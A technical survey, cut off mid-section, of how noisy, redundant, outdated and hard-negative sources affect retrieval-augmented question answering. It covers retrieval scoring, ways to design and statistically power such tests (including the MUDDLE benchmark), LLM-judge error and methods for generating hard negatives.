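# Robustness of retrieval-augmented question answering to noisy, redundant and hard-negative sources

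## How answering from retrieved documents works, and how wrong sources get in

In retrieval-augmented question answering, a language model answers from documents instead of from what it learned in training. A search component selects a few documents that seem relevant to the question, the system copies them into the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Customer-support chatbots often work this way, as do tools that search contracts or company filings. The broader technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

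Retrieval is useful because retraining a model each time a file changes is expensive, and large collections don't fit into a prompt. Small collections need no search, and Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, an engineering post from September 2024, advises giving the model everything if the collection is under about 500 pages. For larger collections, a retriever has to choose which text the model sees, and it will sometimes choose the wrong text.

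### From the index to the answer

An invented company, Brindle Pumps, had revenue of $412 million in 2023 and $388 million in 2022. An analyst asks a question-answering system for the 2023 figure, which is on page 40 of the company's 2023 annual report. The system's collection has a few hundred thousand pages. Page 40 is the gold document, the one known to contain the answer.

Most of the processing happens in the indexing stage, before the analyst types anything. Software converts the files to clean text and cuts it into chunks, usually of no more than a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends building a plain word index alongside the vectors. The word index helps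 when someone needs an exact match. In an example from Anthropic's post, a user searches a support database for "Error code TS-999", and embeddings may return pages about error codes in general instead of pages containing that exact string.

Splitting documents into chunks loses context. Anthropic gives the example of a chunk that reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter" without identifying the company or the quarter. Page 40 has the same problem if Brindle's name appears only on the cover.

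The index can hold page images instead of text. Annual reports are full of tables and charts, and optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts the text from a picture of a page, tends to lose their structure. *Scaling Beyond Context* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes systems that index the OCR text, the page image, or both. Those that index both blend the scores as λ × image score + (1 − λ) × text score, with λ between 0 and 1. In all three, the question and the page become vectors in one shared space.

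When the question arrives, the retriever embeds it, scores every chunk against it and returns the k best. People choose k by trial. Anthropic tried 5, 10 and 20 and got the best results with 20, while Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, settled on 5 and 10 because larger values mostly added irrelevant passages. Some systems then run a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders the retriever's top results. Running it on the whole collection would take too long, so Anthropic reranked only the top 150 chunks and kept 20. The reader, a language model, then gets the question and the remaining chunks and writes an answer, which should be "$412 million".

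### Three ways to score a document

Word-overlap scoring, most often in the form called BM25, gives a document credit for each question word it contains. Rare words earn more than common ones, repeats earn less and less, and long documents lose a little for their length:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L̄))

The sum runs over the question's words t. Here f is the number of times t appears in the document, IDF(t) is larger when fewer documents contain t, L is the document's length, and L̄ is the average document length. The constant k₁ sets how quickly repeats of a word stop adding to the score, and b sets how much document length matters. For the analyst's question, "Brindle" adds a lot to the score, "revenue" a little, and "was" almost nothing.

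Single-vector scoring compares one vector for the question with one for the document, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. If the system has scaled every vector to length 1, the cosine equals the inner product q · d.

Multi-vector scoring keeps a vector for every token. For each question token it takes the best match anywhere in the document, then adds up those best matches. *LEMUR* (2026) writes this score, MaxSim, as

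MaxSim(X, C) = Σ over x in X of max over c in C of ⟨x, c⟩

where X holds the question's token vectors and C the document's. It carries over to page images with little change: in *Stellar* (2026) the document's vectors come from patches of the picture. Only the single best match counts for each question token, as *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (2026) points out, so a page that discusses revenue in ten places may score no better than a page that mentions it once.

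Recall@k can mean either the share of questions for which the gold document is among the top k results, or the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top k. The two agree only when every question has exactly one relevant document, and the difference can be large. *LEDGER* (2026) tested page search inside company annual reports with 10,000 questions. BM25 reached a Recall@1 of 0.069 and a Recall@5 of 0.265, while ColBERT, a multi-vector retriever, reached 0.129 and 0.370. BM25 also had a mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first relevant page) of 0.324, which would be impossible with those recall figures if each question had one relevant page. Many questions must therefore have had several, and the recall figures measure the share of those pages retrieved. Comparing published recall figures requires knowing which calculation each one uses.

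### Why look-alikes rank high

These formulas measure how closely a text resembles the question, and none has a term for whether the text contains the answer. Three small vectors illustrate this, with coordinates that stand for how much a text concerns Brindle, revenue, and anything else.

| Text | Vector | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| The question | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Page 40: states the $412 million, then turns to depreciation and staff numbers | (2, 1, 2) | 3 / (√2 × 3) = 0.71 |
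| The chairman's letter: praises Brindle's revenue at length, gives no figure | (2, 2, 1) | 4 / (√2 × 3) = 0.94 |

The chairman's letter scores much higher than page 40. Adding "$412 million" to the letter would hardly change its vector, and deleting the figure from page 40 would hardly change that page's vector. Real embeddings have far more coordinates, and their meanings are less clear-cut. Training can also teach a model to give some weight to text that looks like an answer.

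*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared how retrievers score documents that contain the answer and documents that only mention the subject. In the easier test, the two documents shared most of their text, but the opening sentence contained the answer in one and only named the subject in the other. Two models from the Dragon family scored the answer document higher on average, while Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled questions, scored it lower. In the harder test, one document gave the answer in a single sentence surrounded by unrelated text, while the other repeated the subject's name but didn't contain the answer. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, for example, the second document repeated the title and added a sentence about the game's reviews. Over 250 such pairs, the best of the eight retrievers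 picked the answer document 8.0% of the time, and Contriever 0.4%.

That second test is unrealistically hard for retrievers, since few real pages surround their one useful sentence with text about a Nigerian town. It shows how badly retrievers can fail, but not how often. Still, ordinary documents will accidentally trigger the same biases toward short texts, early mentions and exact spellings of a name.

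### Five sources for one question

Back to Brindle's 2023 revenue. Apart from page 40, the system might hand the reader any of these.

| Source | Example | Contains the answer? | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated page | A ferry timetable | No | Random distractor |
| Related page without the figure | The chairman's letter | No | Hard negative |
| Last year's near-identical report | Page 40 of the 2022 report, with $388 million | No | Hard negative, and a misleading source if the reader takes the figure for 2023's |
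| Second copy of the right figure | The comparison column in the 2024 report | Yes | Redundant source |
| Page stating a wrong figure | A blog post that gives $421 million | No | Misleading source |

A distractor is any document that reaches the reader but doesn't contain the answer, so everything in the table except the second copy is a distractor. Researchers differ in how finely they divide distractors. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) uses only two categories, random for documents unlike the question and distracting for documents similar to it, which puts the chairman's letter, the old report and the blog post in the same category.

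Unrelated pages seldom rank high. They get in when k is larger than the number of related pages, or when a tester adds them on purpose.

Business documents contain many pages that are related to a question but lack the figure it asks for. *MIDR* (2026) gives the example of a question about a bank's total restructuring charges for 2020, where the correct page was in Wells Fargo's 2021 annual report. Many other companies' pages mention "restructuring charges" in passing, and BM25 did not rank the correct page in its top 100.

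Last year's report is a nastier case, because almost every word in it is right. Li, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *T-GRAG*, describe it with Audi's annual reports: a question about deliveries in 2022 can bring back the 2023 number, since the surrounding text is so alike. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, measured something close to this on facts that change, such as which team an athlete plays for. The store held every version of each fact, and the question asked for the current one. Cosine scoring put an outdated version first for 53.0% of questions and BM25 for 59.2%. Old and new statements name the same person, and that shared name dominates the score, so the ranking between them is close to a coin toss. (The dates sat outside the searchable text here. A year printed on the page would give a retriever a little more to go on.)

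A printed year may not be enough for embeddings to tell one year's report from another's. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions like "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. The models ranked the correct answer higher 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and did no better than guessing on four-digit integers. The test excluded dates and asked for comparisons of size, so it applies to "2022" against "2023" only by analogy. BM25 can match "2023" exactly, but Brindle's 2022 report probably includes an outlook for 2023, so it would match too.

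The problem also occurs outside finance. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers regulations and terms of service, where an amendment might cut a refund period from 30 days to 14 and leave the surrounding text unchanged, and it treats the superseded versions as hard negatives. Documents can also be nearly identical without being versions of each other. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) searched 362 non-disclosure agreements, which share most of their boilerplate, and more than 95% of the retrieved chunks came from the wrong agreement.

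The second copy of the right figure is mostly harmless for this question, but it takes up one of the k places. Testers may also mark it as lacking the answer because it isn't page 40, which would create a false negative.

Researchers usually create the passages that contain false information. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a dataset built by replacing key names in gold passages with other names of the same type. The resulting passages are fluent and on topic but false, so a retriever that scores similarity has very little basis for telling them from the originals.

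### Hard for the retriever, hard for the reader

Papers in this area use "hard" in two senses. A document is hard for the retriever if it scores near or above the gold document, and hard for the reader, the model that writes the answer, if the reader has trouble ignoring it in the prompt. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) uses separate terms, defining hard negatives relative to the ranker and distracting passages relative to the reader. Retriever developers use hard negatives in contrastive training, which teaches a model to score them below the right document, whereas *MUDDLE* (2026) puts them in the prompt to test the reader.

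The pairs that Fayyaz and colleagues built show that documents can be extremely hard for retrievers but affect the reader differently. Their original look-alike contained no answer, and they made a second version by adding a sentence with a false one. Both versions were extremely hard for retrievers, which ranked the false-answer version above the gold document every time. GPT-4o, the reader, answered 93.6% of questions correctly from the gold document. Its accuracy fell to roughly its no-document level with the original look-alike, and below that level with the false-answer version.

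In practice the two kinds of hardness tend to occur together. Amiraz and colleagues measured the distracting effect of wrong passages, which is the probability that a reader answers instead of abstaining when it sees only that passage. Passages that retrievers ranked higher were more distracting, and adding a reranker raised the effect further in the top five positions. Cuconasu and colleagues found at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten for over 60% of questions, and the pipelines that retrieved more relevant passages also retrieved more harmful ones. A better retriever is still worth having, but the wrong documents it returns are the most convincing ones.

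Despite the correlation, a document that is hard for the retriever to reject isn't always hard for the reader. Page 40 of the 2022 report is about as hard for a retriever as a document can be, but a careful reader can discard it after seeing "2022" at the top of the table. If the chunk has lost that heading, the reader can't check the year.

### What the models already know

A reader can also answer from the language model's memory. Its no-retrieval accuracy is how often it is right with no documents. Murshed's two readers got 8.8% and 24.4% of the questions right this way, and the share would presumably be higher for questions about a famous company's revenue. So a correct answer doesn't prove that retrieval worked, and a wrong answer may come from memory rather than a bad document. For example, a reader that remembers Brindle's $388 million could give that figure even with page 40 in the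 prompt. Li and colleagues chose Audi's reports partly because language models had not seen most of their content. Reuter and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring the retrieved text instead of a reader's answers.

Most retrievers start out as language models and keep some of what those models learned. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight retrievers pairs of sentences that were identical except for the answer they named. The more strongly a retriever's underlying model favoured one answer, the higher the retriever tended to score the sentence that named it, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. A weaker correlation (0.13 to 0.30) remained even when the sentence with the familiar answer was about a different relation from the one in the question. These were short template sentences with one-token answers, so the size of the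 effect on real pages is uncertain. A bias in this direction is a problem for any collection whose facts have changed since the retriever was trained, because the familiar answer is then often outdated.

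## Designing a test that isolates the effect of wrong sources

Suppose the analyst asks for Brindle's 2023 revenue and the system wrongly answers "$388 million". The retriever may have missed page 40. It may have found page 40 along with the matching page of the 2022 report, and the reader took the figure from the wrong one. The prompt may have been so long that the reader missed the figure, regardless of what the other pages were about. Or the reader may have produced $388 million from its training data instead of using the documents. One accuracy score for the whole system can't separate these causes, so a tester has to ask the same questions several times, changing one thing each time.

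### Five conditions

| Condition | What the reader gets for the Brindle question | What the score is for |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | The question alone | How much the reader knows already |
| Gold only | Page 40 | How well it reads when search is perfect |
| Gold plus random distractors | Page 40 and unrelated pages, such as a ferry timetable | Subtracted from gold only: the cost of extra text |
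| Gold plus hard negatives | Page 40, the chairman's letter and the 2022 page, at the same total length | Subtracted from the random condition: the cost of resemblance |
| Distractors only | The chairman's letter and the 2022 page, without page 40 | Whether the reader admits that it can't answer |

The no-documents and gold-only scores show whether the questions are worth using. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) says that, for a benchmark to be valid, accuracy should be low without documents and rise a lot when the reader gets the right ones. If a reader already answers 80% of the questions from memory, retrieval can add at most 20 percentage points.

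Comparing gold passages alone with gold plus hard negatives does not isolate the effect of wrong sources, because adding hard negatives changes both the amount of text and its resemblance to the question. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested a small reader, Phi-2, which matched the reference answer exactly on 52.5% of questions when it saw only the gold passage and on 24.5% when it also saw 19 hard negatives. They then replaced 15 of the 19 with passages that the retriever had ranked far down the list, keeping the number and length of passages the same. Accuracy rose only to 30.5%. So the resemblance of those 15 passages to the question accounts for 6 of the 28 percentage points lost, and the other 22 come from some mixture of the longer prompt and the four remaining hard negatives.

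The effect also depended on passage length. With 50-word passages, a second reader, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained 4.5 points from the replacement (95% interval −0.5 to 9.5). With 80-word passages, its exact-match score did not improve.

In the distractors-only condition, the reader should abstain. Running this condition with one passage at a time measures each passage's distracting effect. The result depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) told its reader to answer only from the context and gave it three true but off-topic passages, and the reader abstained all 147 times. With no documents, the same reader got 83.7% right, but the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the no-documents condition had no context to answer from and so needed a different instruction. Constant abstention under a strict prompt shows that the reader follows instructions, but it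 shows little about how the reader would behave under a looser prompt.

### Scoring the retriever and the reader separately

Hard negatives can defeat the retriever, the reader or both, and the whole-system score blends the two kinds of failure:

accuracy = R × A₁ + (1 − R) × A₀

R is the share of questions for which the retriever returns the gold document, A₁ is the reader's accuracy when the gold document is in the prompt, and A₀ is its accuracy when it isn't. If R = 0.80, A₁ = 0.90 and A₀ = 0.20, overall accuracy is R·A₁ + (1 − R)·A₀ = 0.76. That figure alone doesn't show whether to improve the reader or the retriever. A better reader with A₁ = 0.95 would raise overall accuracy to 0.80. A better retriever with R = 0.90 would raise it to 0.83, provided A₁ stayed at 0.90 despite the more convincing distractors that a better retriever also returns.

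The tester scores the retriever on its ranking, with the hard negatives in the collection, and scores the reader on prompts assembled by hand that always contain the gold document. When a question needs several documents, the tester should score the retriever with PerfRecall@k, the share of questions for which all the needed evidence is in the top k, because one missing page can spoil the answer.

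### Equal length and a controlled position

Two prompts with five documents each can differ a lot in length. Repantis and colleagues cut every passage to the same number of words. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) trimmed passages to roughly 100–150 tokens, then held the total length fixed and varied the share of hard distractors, with 200 questions per setting. This design requires more runs, but it shows how the damage grows as the share of hard distractors increases.

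The position of the gold document needs the same care. Readers tend to do best when the evidence is near the start or the end of a long prompt and worst when it is in the middle. If page 40 comes first in one condition and fourth in another, the difference in position will look like an effect of the distractors. A tester can rotate the gold document through several positions and average the results. The cheaper option is to draw one random position per question and reuse it in every condition with the same number of documents. (Some researchers turn sensitivity to the order and number of documents into scores of their own.)

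The position of a source relative to the question also matters. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) gave a model eight frames from a video plus a transcript excerpt, and moved the same excerpt around the prompt. The excerpt raised accuracy by 4.4 points when it came before the question. In three positions after the question, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.9 points, and none of these gains was distinguishable from zero.

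### Taking the reader's memory out of the test

A reader's memory also makes hard negatives look less harmful than they are. If the reader knows 40% of the answers and hard negatives mislead it on 10% of the other questions, the measured damage is only 6 points. A reader that knows more will look more robust even if it is no better at reading.

One remedy is to remove the questions that models can answer without documents. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long case files, tested three models on all 1,604 of its questions with no documents and removed the 190 (11.8%) that several of them got right. This filter becomes less effective over time because newer models will have learned more. It also makes the no-documents score on the remaining questions artificially low, because it removes questions that models got right without documents.

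Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) changed the facts instead in *PRGB Benchmark*. Their Placeholder-RAG benchmark starts from facts in three parts, such as (2016 Olympics, host country, Brazil). They blank out the value, have a language model write a document around the blank, and fill the blank with other values of the same type. Applied to page 40, this method would produce three versions, with revenue of $297 million, $655 million and $1.1 billion, and the reader would have to report the figure in each. A reader that answers $412 million from memory would get all three wrong. The score for a question is the average over its versions.

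The benchmark has 3,887 English and 3,387 Chinese questions, with weak, moderate and hard distractors. For a question about the 2016 Olympics, a weak distractor is about something unrelated, a moderate one is about a similar event, such as the 2020 Olympics, and a hard one makes a general statement about the Olympics that may conflict with the facts about 2016. Tan and colleagues kept the number of distractors at five and changed the mix. On the Chinese filtering questions, which only require the model to pick out one fact, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 95.3% with five weak distractors to 80.8% with one weak, three moderate and one hard. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 95.6% to 92.9%. The English drops were smaller, at 4.3 points for the 7B model and 1.7 for the 72B.

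For around 30% of questions, the Qwen2.5 models answered correctly with some of the substituted values and incorrectly with others. A test with only one value per question would have counted each of these questions as either a success or a failure.

For famous subjects, the method does not fully isolate reading skill. The substituted value contradicts what the model learned in training, so the score also depends on whether the model follows the document or its memory. Language models also wrote the documents, which are probably tidier than real ones. Some of the reported scores differ between versions of the paper. In the preprint, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reported overall English scores of 60.8% for GPT-4.1 and 60.9% for GPT-4o. The conference paper gives 72.3% and 70.9%, while the other models' scores are the same in both.

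### MUDDLE

*MUDDLE*, published in August 2026, compares hard negatives with random distractors using whole documents. Its 270 questions cover 85 source documents of 9 to 198 pages and come from MMLongBench-Doc, an existing set of human-written questions about long PDFs. The team kept only questions answerable from text and tables, because converting a PDF to markdown, a plain-text format, loses the figures. Every question appears in five conditions: the source alone, the source with two or four hard negatives, and the source with two or four random distractors. *MUDDLE* doesn't test readers with no documents or with only distractors, so the results can't show how much the readers remembered.

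Each source document got its own four hard negatives, in these steps:

1. For academic sources, the team searched Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, and kept the top eight results. For manuals, filings and the like, they searched the web for PDFs and kept those whose word-weighted similarity to the source (TF-IDF cosine) was between about 0.30 and 0.85, which leaves out both unrelated documents and near-copies.
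2. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to answer the question from the candidate's title and abstract alone. If its answer matched the reference, the team discarded the candidate.
3. A Claude reviewer rated the survivors on shared subject, answer leakage and document type. A fixed rule turned the ratings into good, weak or bad, and only good candidates stayed.
4. Two automatic gates followed: the candidate had to share less than 45% of its vocabulary with the source (Jaccard overlap), and a word search had to find no trace of the answer.
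5. Every distractor had to be 10 to 40 pages long. The team replaced 86 documents outside that range instead of cutting them.
6. People reviewed 274 items, passed 232 and sent 42 back for repair.

The random distractors are hard negatives for other questions, drawn from a pool of 339 documents. Both kinds of distractor therefore have the same origin and range of lengths, and differ mainly in whether they concern the source's topic.

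Accuracy on the markdown version, in percent:

| Reader | Source alone | 2 hard | 2 random | 4 hard | 4 random | Hard minus random, at 2 | Hard minus random, at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 | −3.0 | −4.1 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 | −1.1 | +1.5 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 | +0.7 | −2.5 |

gpt-5-mini scored 3.0 points lower with two hard negatives than with two random documents, and 4.1 points lower with four. Pooled over both sizes, the difference has p = 0.016. Gemini's score barely changed in any condition and was slightly higher with four hard negatives than with four random documents. Grok scored 6.2 points lower with four hard negatives than with the source alone (p = 0.026), but 3.7 points of that drop also occurred with random documents.

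These results are limited because the distractor conditions ran on text only and each cell of the table is a single run. The conditions used text because a source plus several PDFs or page images often exceeds what providers accept in one request. With the source alone, gpt-5-mini scored 80.4% on both page images and PDFs but 76.3% on markdown, so converting to text lowered its score about as much as the hard negatives did.

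The lengths don't quite match either. Page counts are close (medians of 84 and 86 with two distractors), but the prompts with two hard negatives have a median of 278,000 characters, against 251,000 with two random documents. Going from two to four random documents added about 112,000 characters and lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 1.9 points. At that rate, the extra 27,000 characters would explain roughly half a point of the 3.0-point gap. This crude estimate suggests that length isn't the main cause. Some documents in the random pool will be on topic by accident, which instead shrinks the measured gap.

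The team drew the position of the source separately for each combination of question and context. The position is therefore the same for every reader model, but for the same question it can differ between a context with two hard negatives and one with two random documents, which adds noise to the most important comparison. The team also based its main claim on gpt-5-mini because that model's results varied most across conditions. Choosing the most responsive of three models makes the p-value look somewhat stronger than it should.

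### What three points on 270 questions are worth

With two distractors, gpt-5-mini answered 207 of 270 questions correctly when the distractors were random documents and 199 when they were hard negatives, a difference of eight questions, or about three percentage points. Whether this difference is due to chance depends on how many questions the reader got right in one condition and wrong in the other (discordant pairs), which accuracy tables leave out. Questions that the reader gets right both times, or wrong both times, provide no information about which condition is harder.

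Here are invented counts that fit the totals:

| | Right beside hard negatives | Wrong beside hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Right beside random documents | 187 | 20 |
| Wrong beside random documents | 12 | 51 |

The 32 discordant questions split 20 to 12. If the type of distractor made no difference, each would be a coin flip. The sign test calculates how often 32 flips would split at least this unevenly. The chance of 20 or more heads is 0.108, and doubling it to allow for either direction gives p = 0.22, so luck alone would produce a gap at least this big about one time in five.

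The same eight-question gap can mean very different things:

| Right only beside random | Right only beside hard | p (sign test) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 | 260 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.057 | 460 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.22 | 1,050 |
| 31 | 23 | 0.34 | 1,780 |

The last column is the number of questions that would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5% threshold. It comes from the standard formula for paired yes/no results, which Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies to model leaderboards. With d for the share of discordant questions and δ for the gap in accuracy, it can be written as:

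N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

For the 20-to-12 split, d is 32/270 and δ is 8/270, which gives about 1,050.

The published p-values suggest which row is realistic. With four hard negatives, gpt-5-mini answered 15 fewer questions correctly than with the source alone (p = 0.008). A standard paired test gives that p-value when about 32 questions, or 12% of the set, are discordant. The pooled result implies nearly the same share. So the 20-to-12 row is probably close, and the gap at two distractors is weak evidence on its own. Pooling lowers p to 0.016, but it counts every question twice, and the two hard negatives in the smaller condition appear again in the larger one. A test that treats those 540 pairs as independent will give a p-value that is too small.

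At 12% discordance, a test with 270 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more. The results for Gemini and Grok don't show that hard negatives are harmless to those models, because the test would usually have missed a real 3-point drop.

Using the same questions in every condition (pairing) is still by far the most efficient way to reduce the number of questions a test needs. Had the team used different questions in each condition, it would have needed about 3,300 per condition to detect the same gap. Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 leaderboard comparisons. Kotawala also found that several popular calculators give a figure for unpaired designs, and that applying the usual adjustment for pairing to this figure gives about half the number of questions needed. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation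 of 0.30, the result is 515 questions when the correct number is 1,028.

A test with too few questions can get the direction of an effect wrong. In Lin's study, a method for choosing frames beat even sampling by 1.2 points on 900 video questions, but the sign of the difference flipped in 35.8% of 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions. Questions that share a document can add to the uncertainty because they also share its hard negatives, and MUDDLE has up to 17 questions per document. Grouping by video hardly changed Lin's confidence intervals, but when Kotawala grouped benchmark questions by subject, the number of unresolved leaderboard gaps rose from four of nine to six. Resampling whole documents instead of single questions when computing the confidence interval accounts for this and takes no extra effort.

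Averaging over repeated runs also makes smaller differences detectable. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured the noise due to the choice of questions separately from the noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time. The run-to-run noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On a coding test with 164 questions, two models had to differ by about 11 points to reach significance with unpaired single runs, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over several runs. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Averaging can't remove the noise due to the choice of questions, so beyond some point only adding questions helps.

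### When a model does the grading

Reader models phrase answers in their own words, so most tests have a second model, the judge, compare each answer with a reference. MUDDLE used gpt-5.4-nano as the judge. Matching strings is worse. In the pilot for *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), exact matching rejected 42% of the correct answers.

Judges reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. In Feng and colleagues' development data, a judge working from reference answers wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and wrongly accepted 5, mostly because the references were incomplete. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a similar pattern on its legal benchmark, with 10.8% of all answers wrongly rejected and 0.9% wrongly accepted. Short factual answers are easier to grade. In *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding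 Systems* (2026), a different judge agreed with a human on 98.3% of verdicts on a sample that included MMLongBench-Doc, the source of MUDDLE's questions.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the arithmetic. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of correct answers and rejects a share q₀ of wrong ones, then

reported accuracy = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true accuracy + (1 − q₀)

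The legal benchmark's figures give q₁ = 0.85 and q₀ = 0.97. If those rates are the same in both conditions, the constant cancels and a true gap of 3.0 points is measured as about 2.5. This shrinkage is tolerable, and a tester can correct for it by estimating both rates from a sample of human-graded answers.

A judge can create a false gap between conditions if its error rates differ between them. A reader surrounded by hard negatives may hedge more or add details from the other documents, and a judge may be harsher on such answers. If true accuracy is 75% in both conditions, a judge that rejects 15% of correct answers in one and 18% in the other creates a gap of more than two points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger differences between two models' answers to the same biology questions: q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for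 the other. In one comparison in Fiedler's case study, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates reversed the sign of the difference between them.

The reference answers can be wrong too. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected 106 of MMLongBench-Doc's 1,082 annotations, including 10 questions attached to the wrong PDF. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) audited the same set separately, modifying 251 items and removing 16. MUDDLE's reviewers checked that each answer was recoverable from its source, which should have caught some of these errors. When a reference answer is wrong, the reader is usually marked wrong in every condition, so the error seldom biases the comparison, but it makes the question useless.

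Pairing makes the human check quick. With 32 discordant questions, two people can grade all 64 answers in an afternoon without knowing which condition each answer came from. They should also grade the answers to a random sample of the other questions, because a judge that wrongly rejects an answer in one condition can hide a real difference as easily as it can create a false one.

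## Making hard negatives from text

Comparing hard negatives with random distractors requires several look-alike passages for each of several hundred questions, far too many to write by hand. Testers have borrowed most of their methods for producing these passages from retriever training, which needed hard negatives years earlier because a retriever learns little from obviously wrong passages. The methods range from keyword search, which takes the least compute, to having a language model write new passages for every question, which takes the most.

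### Taking the top results of a search

The keyword method runs BM25 on the question, throws out passages that contain the answer, and keeps the highest-ranked of the rest. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, used it to train DPR, an early embedding retriever that beat BM25 on four of five question sets. Their collection was 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. Training adjusted the retriever to lower this loss for each question:

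L = −log( e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + Σ e^(s⁻)) )

Here s⁺ is the retriever's score for the gold passage, and the sum runs over its scores s⁻ for the negatives. If the gold passage scores 10 and the only negative scores 0, the loss is about 0.00005, so this example barely changes the retriever. If the negative scores 9, the loss is 0.31. In one setup, each question already had 31 negatives, the gold passages of the other questions in its training batch. Adding one BM25 negative per question raised the share of questions with an answer in the top five results from 52.1% to 65.0%. Adding two gave 64.5%.

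Some tests still use BM25. *The First Drop of Ink* took its hard distractors from a BM25 search of Wikipedia and used a small language model to remove any that gave the answer in other words. BM25 is known to favour exact word matches, as *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) points out. For the Brindle question, it would find pages that repeat "Brindle" and "revenue" and probably miss one that discusses "group turnover".

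Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, used the retriever they were training to find negatives. They embedded the whole collection, searched it with each training question, and sampled a negative from the top 200 results, excluding gold passages. Every 10,000 batches they refreshed the index with a newer version of the retriever, so the negatives kept up with its mistakes. Re-embedding the collection took about 10 hours, so they ran it alongside training.

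In their comparison with BM25, only 15% of the BM25 negatives were among the 100 wrong passages that the embedding retriever scored highest. The figure comes from one 2020 retriever, but it suggests that a test built from BM25 negatives would leave out most of the wrong passages that an embedding-based system passes to its reader. Testers also don't need to keep refreshing an index, since the system under test already has one. They only need to repeat the search when someone replaces the embedding model.

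If the system has a reranker, the tester can run the top search results through it and keep the wrong passages it ranks highest. Xiong and colleagues timed a reranker at 1.15 seconds per question for 100 documents, compared with about 12 milliseconds for the embedding search. That difference matters for a live service, but at that speed reranking the results for 500 test questions would take less than ten minutes.

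### Measuring how distracting a passage is

A high rank shows that a passage fooled the retriever. To find out how it affects a reader, Amiraz and colleagues defined the distracting effect (DE) of a passage p for a question q:

DE(q, p) = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

They computed it in four steps:

1. Put the question and the single passage in a prompt that tells the reader to answer only from the documents, and to write NO-RESPONSE if they don't contain the answer.
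2. Add "NO-RESPONSE" at the end, as if the reader had already written it.
3. Run the model once and look up the probability it assigned to the first token of that string.
4. Subtract that probability from 1.

A reader that gives NO-RESPONSE a probability of 0.9 after seeing the chairman's letter has a DE of 0.1 for that letter. The calculation takes little compute because the reader doesn't have to generate any text. Amiraz and colleagues counted a passage as a hard distractor if its DE was above 0.8 and as a weak one if it was below 0.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, 72% of the scores fell into one of these two bands.

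They ran seven open models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 4,700 questions from four public datasets. They first excluded passages that contained or implied the reference answer. High-ranked passages distracted the models more, and reranked ones more still. Their explanation is that the retriever has already wrongly scored a distracting passage near the top as relevant, and if the passage stays there after reranking, a second model has made the same mistake.

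### Steering the search away from the answer

Ordinary search has an awkward side effect for this purpose: many of the best matches contain the answer, and the tester has to discard them. Amiraz and colleagues tried changing the query instead. Their answer-skewed retriever subtracts the answer's embedding from the question's:

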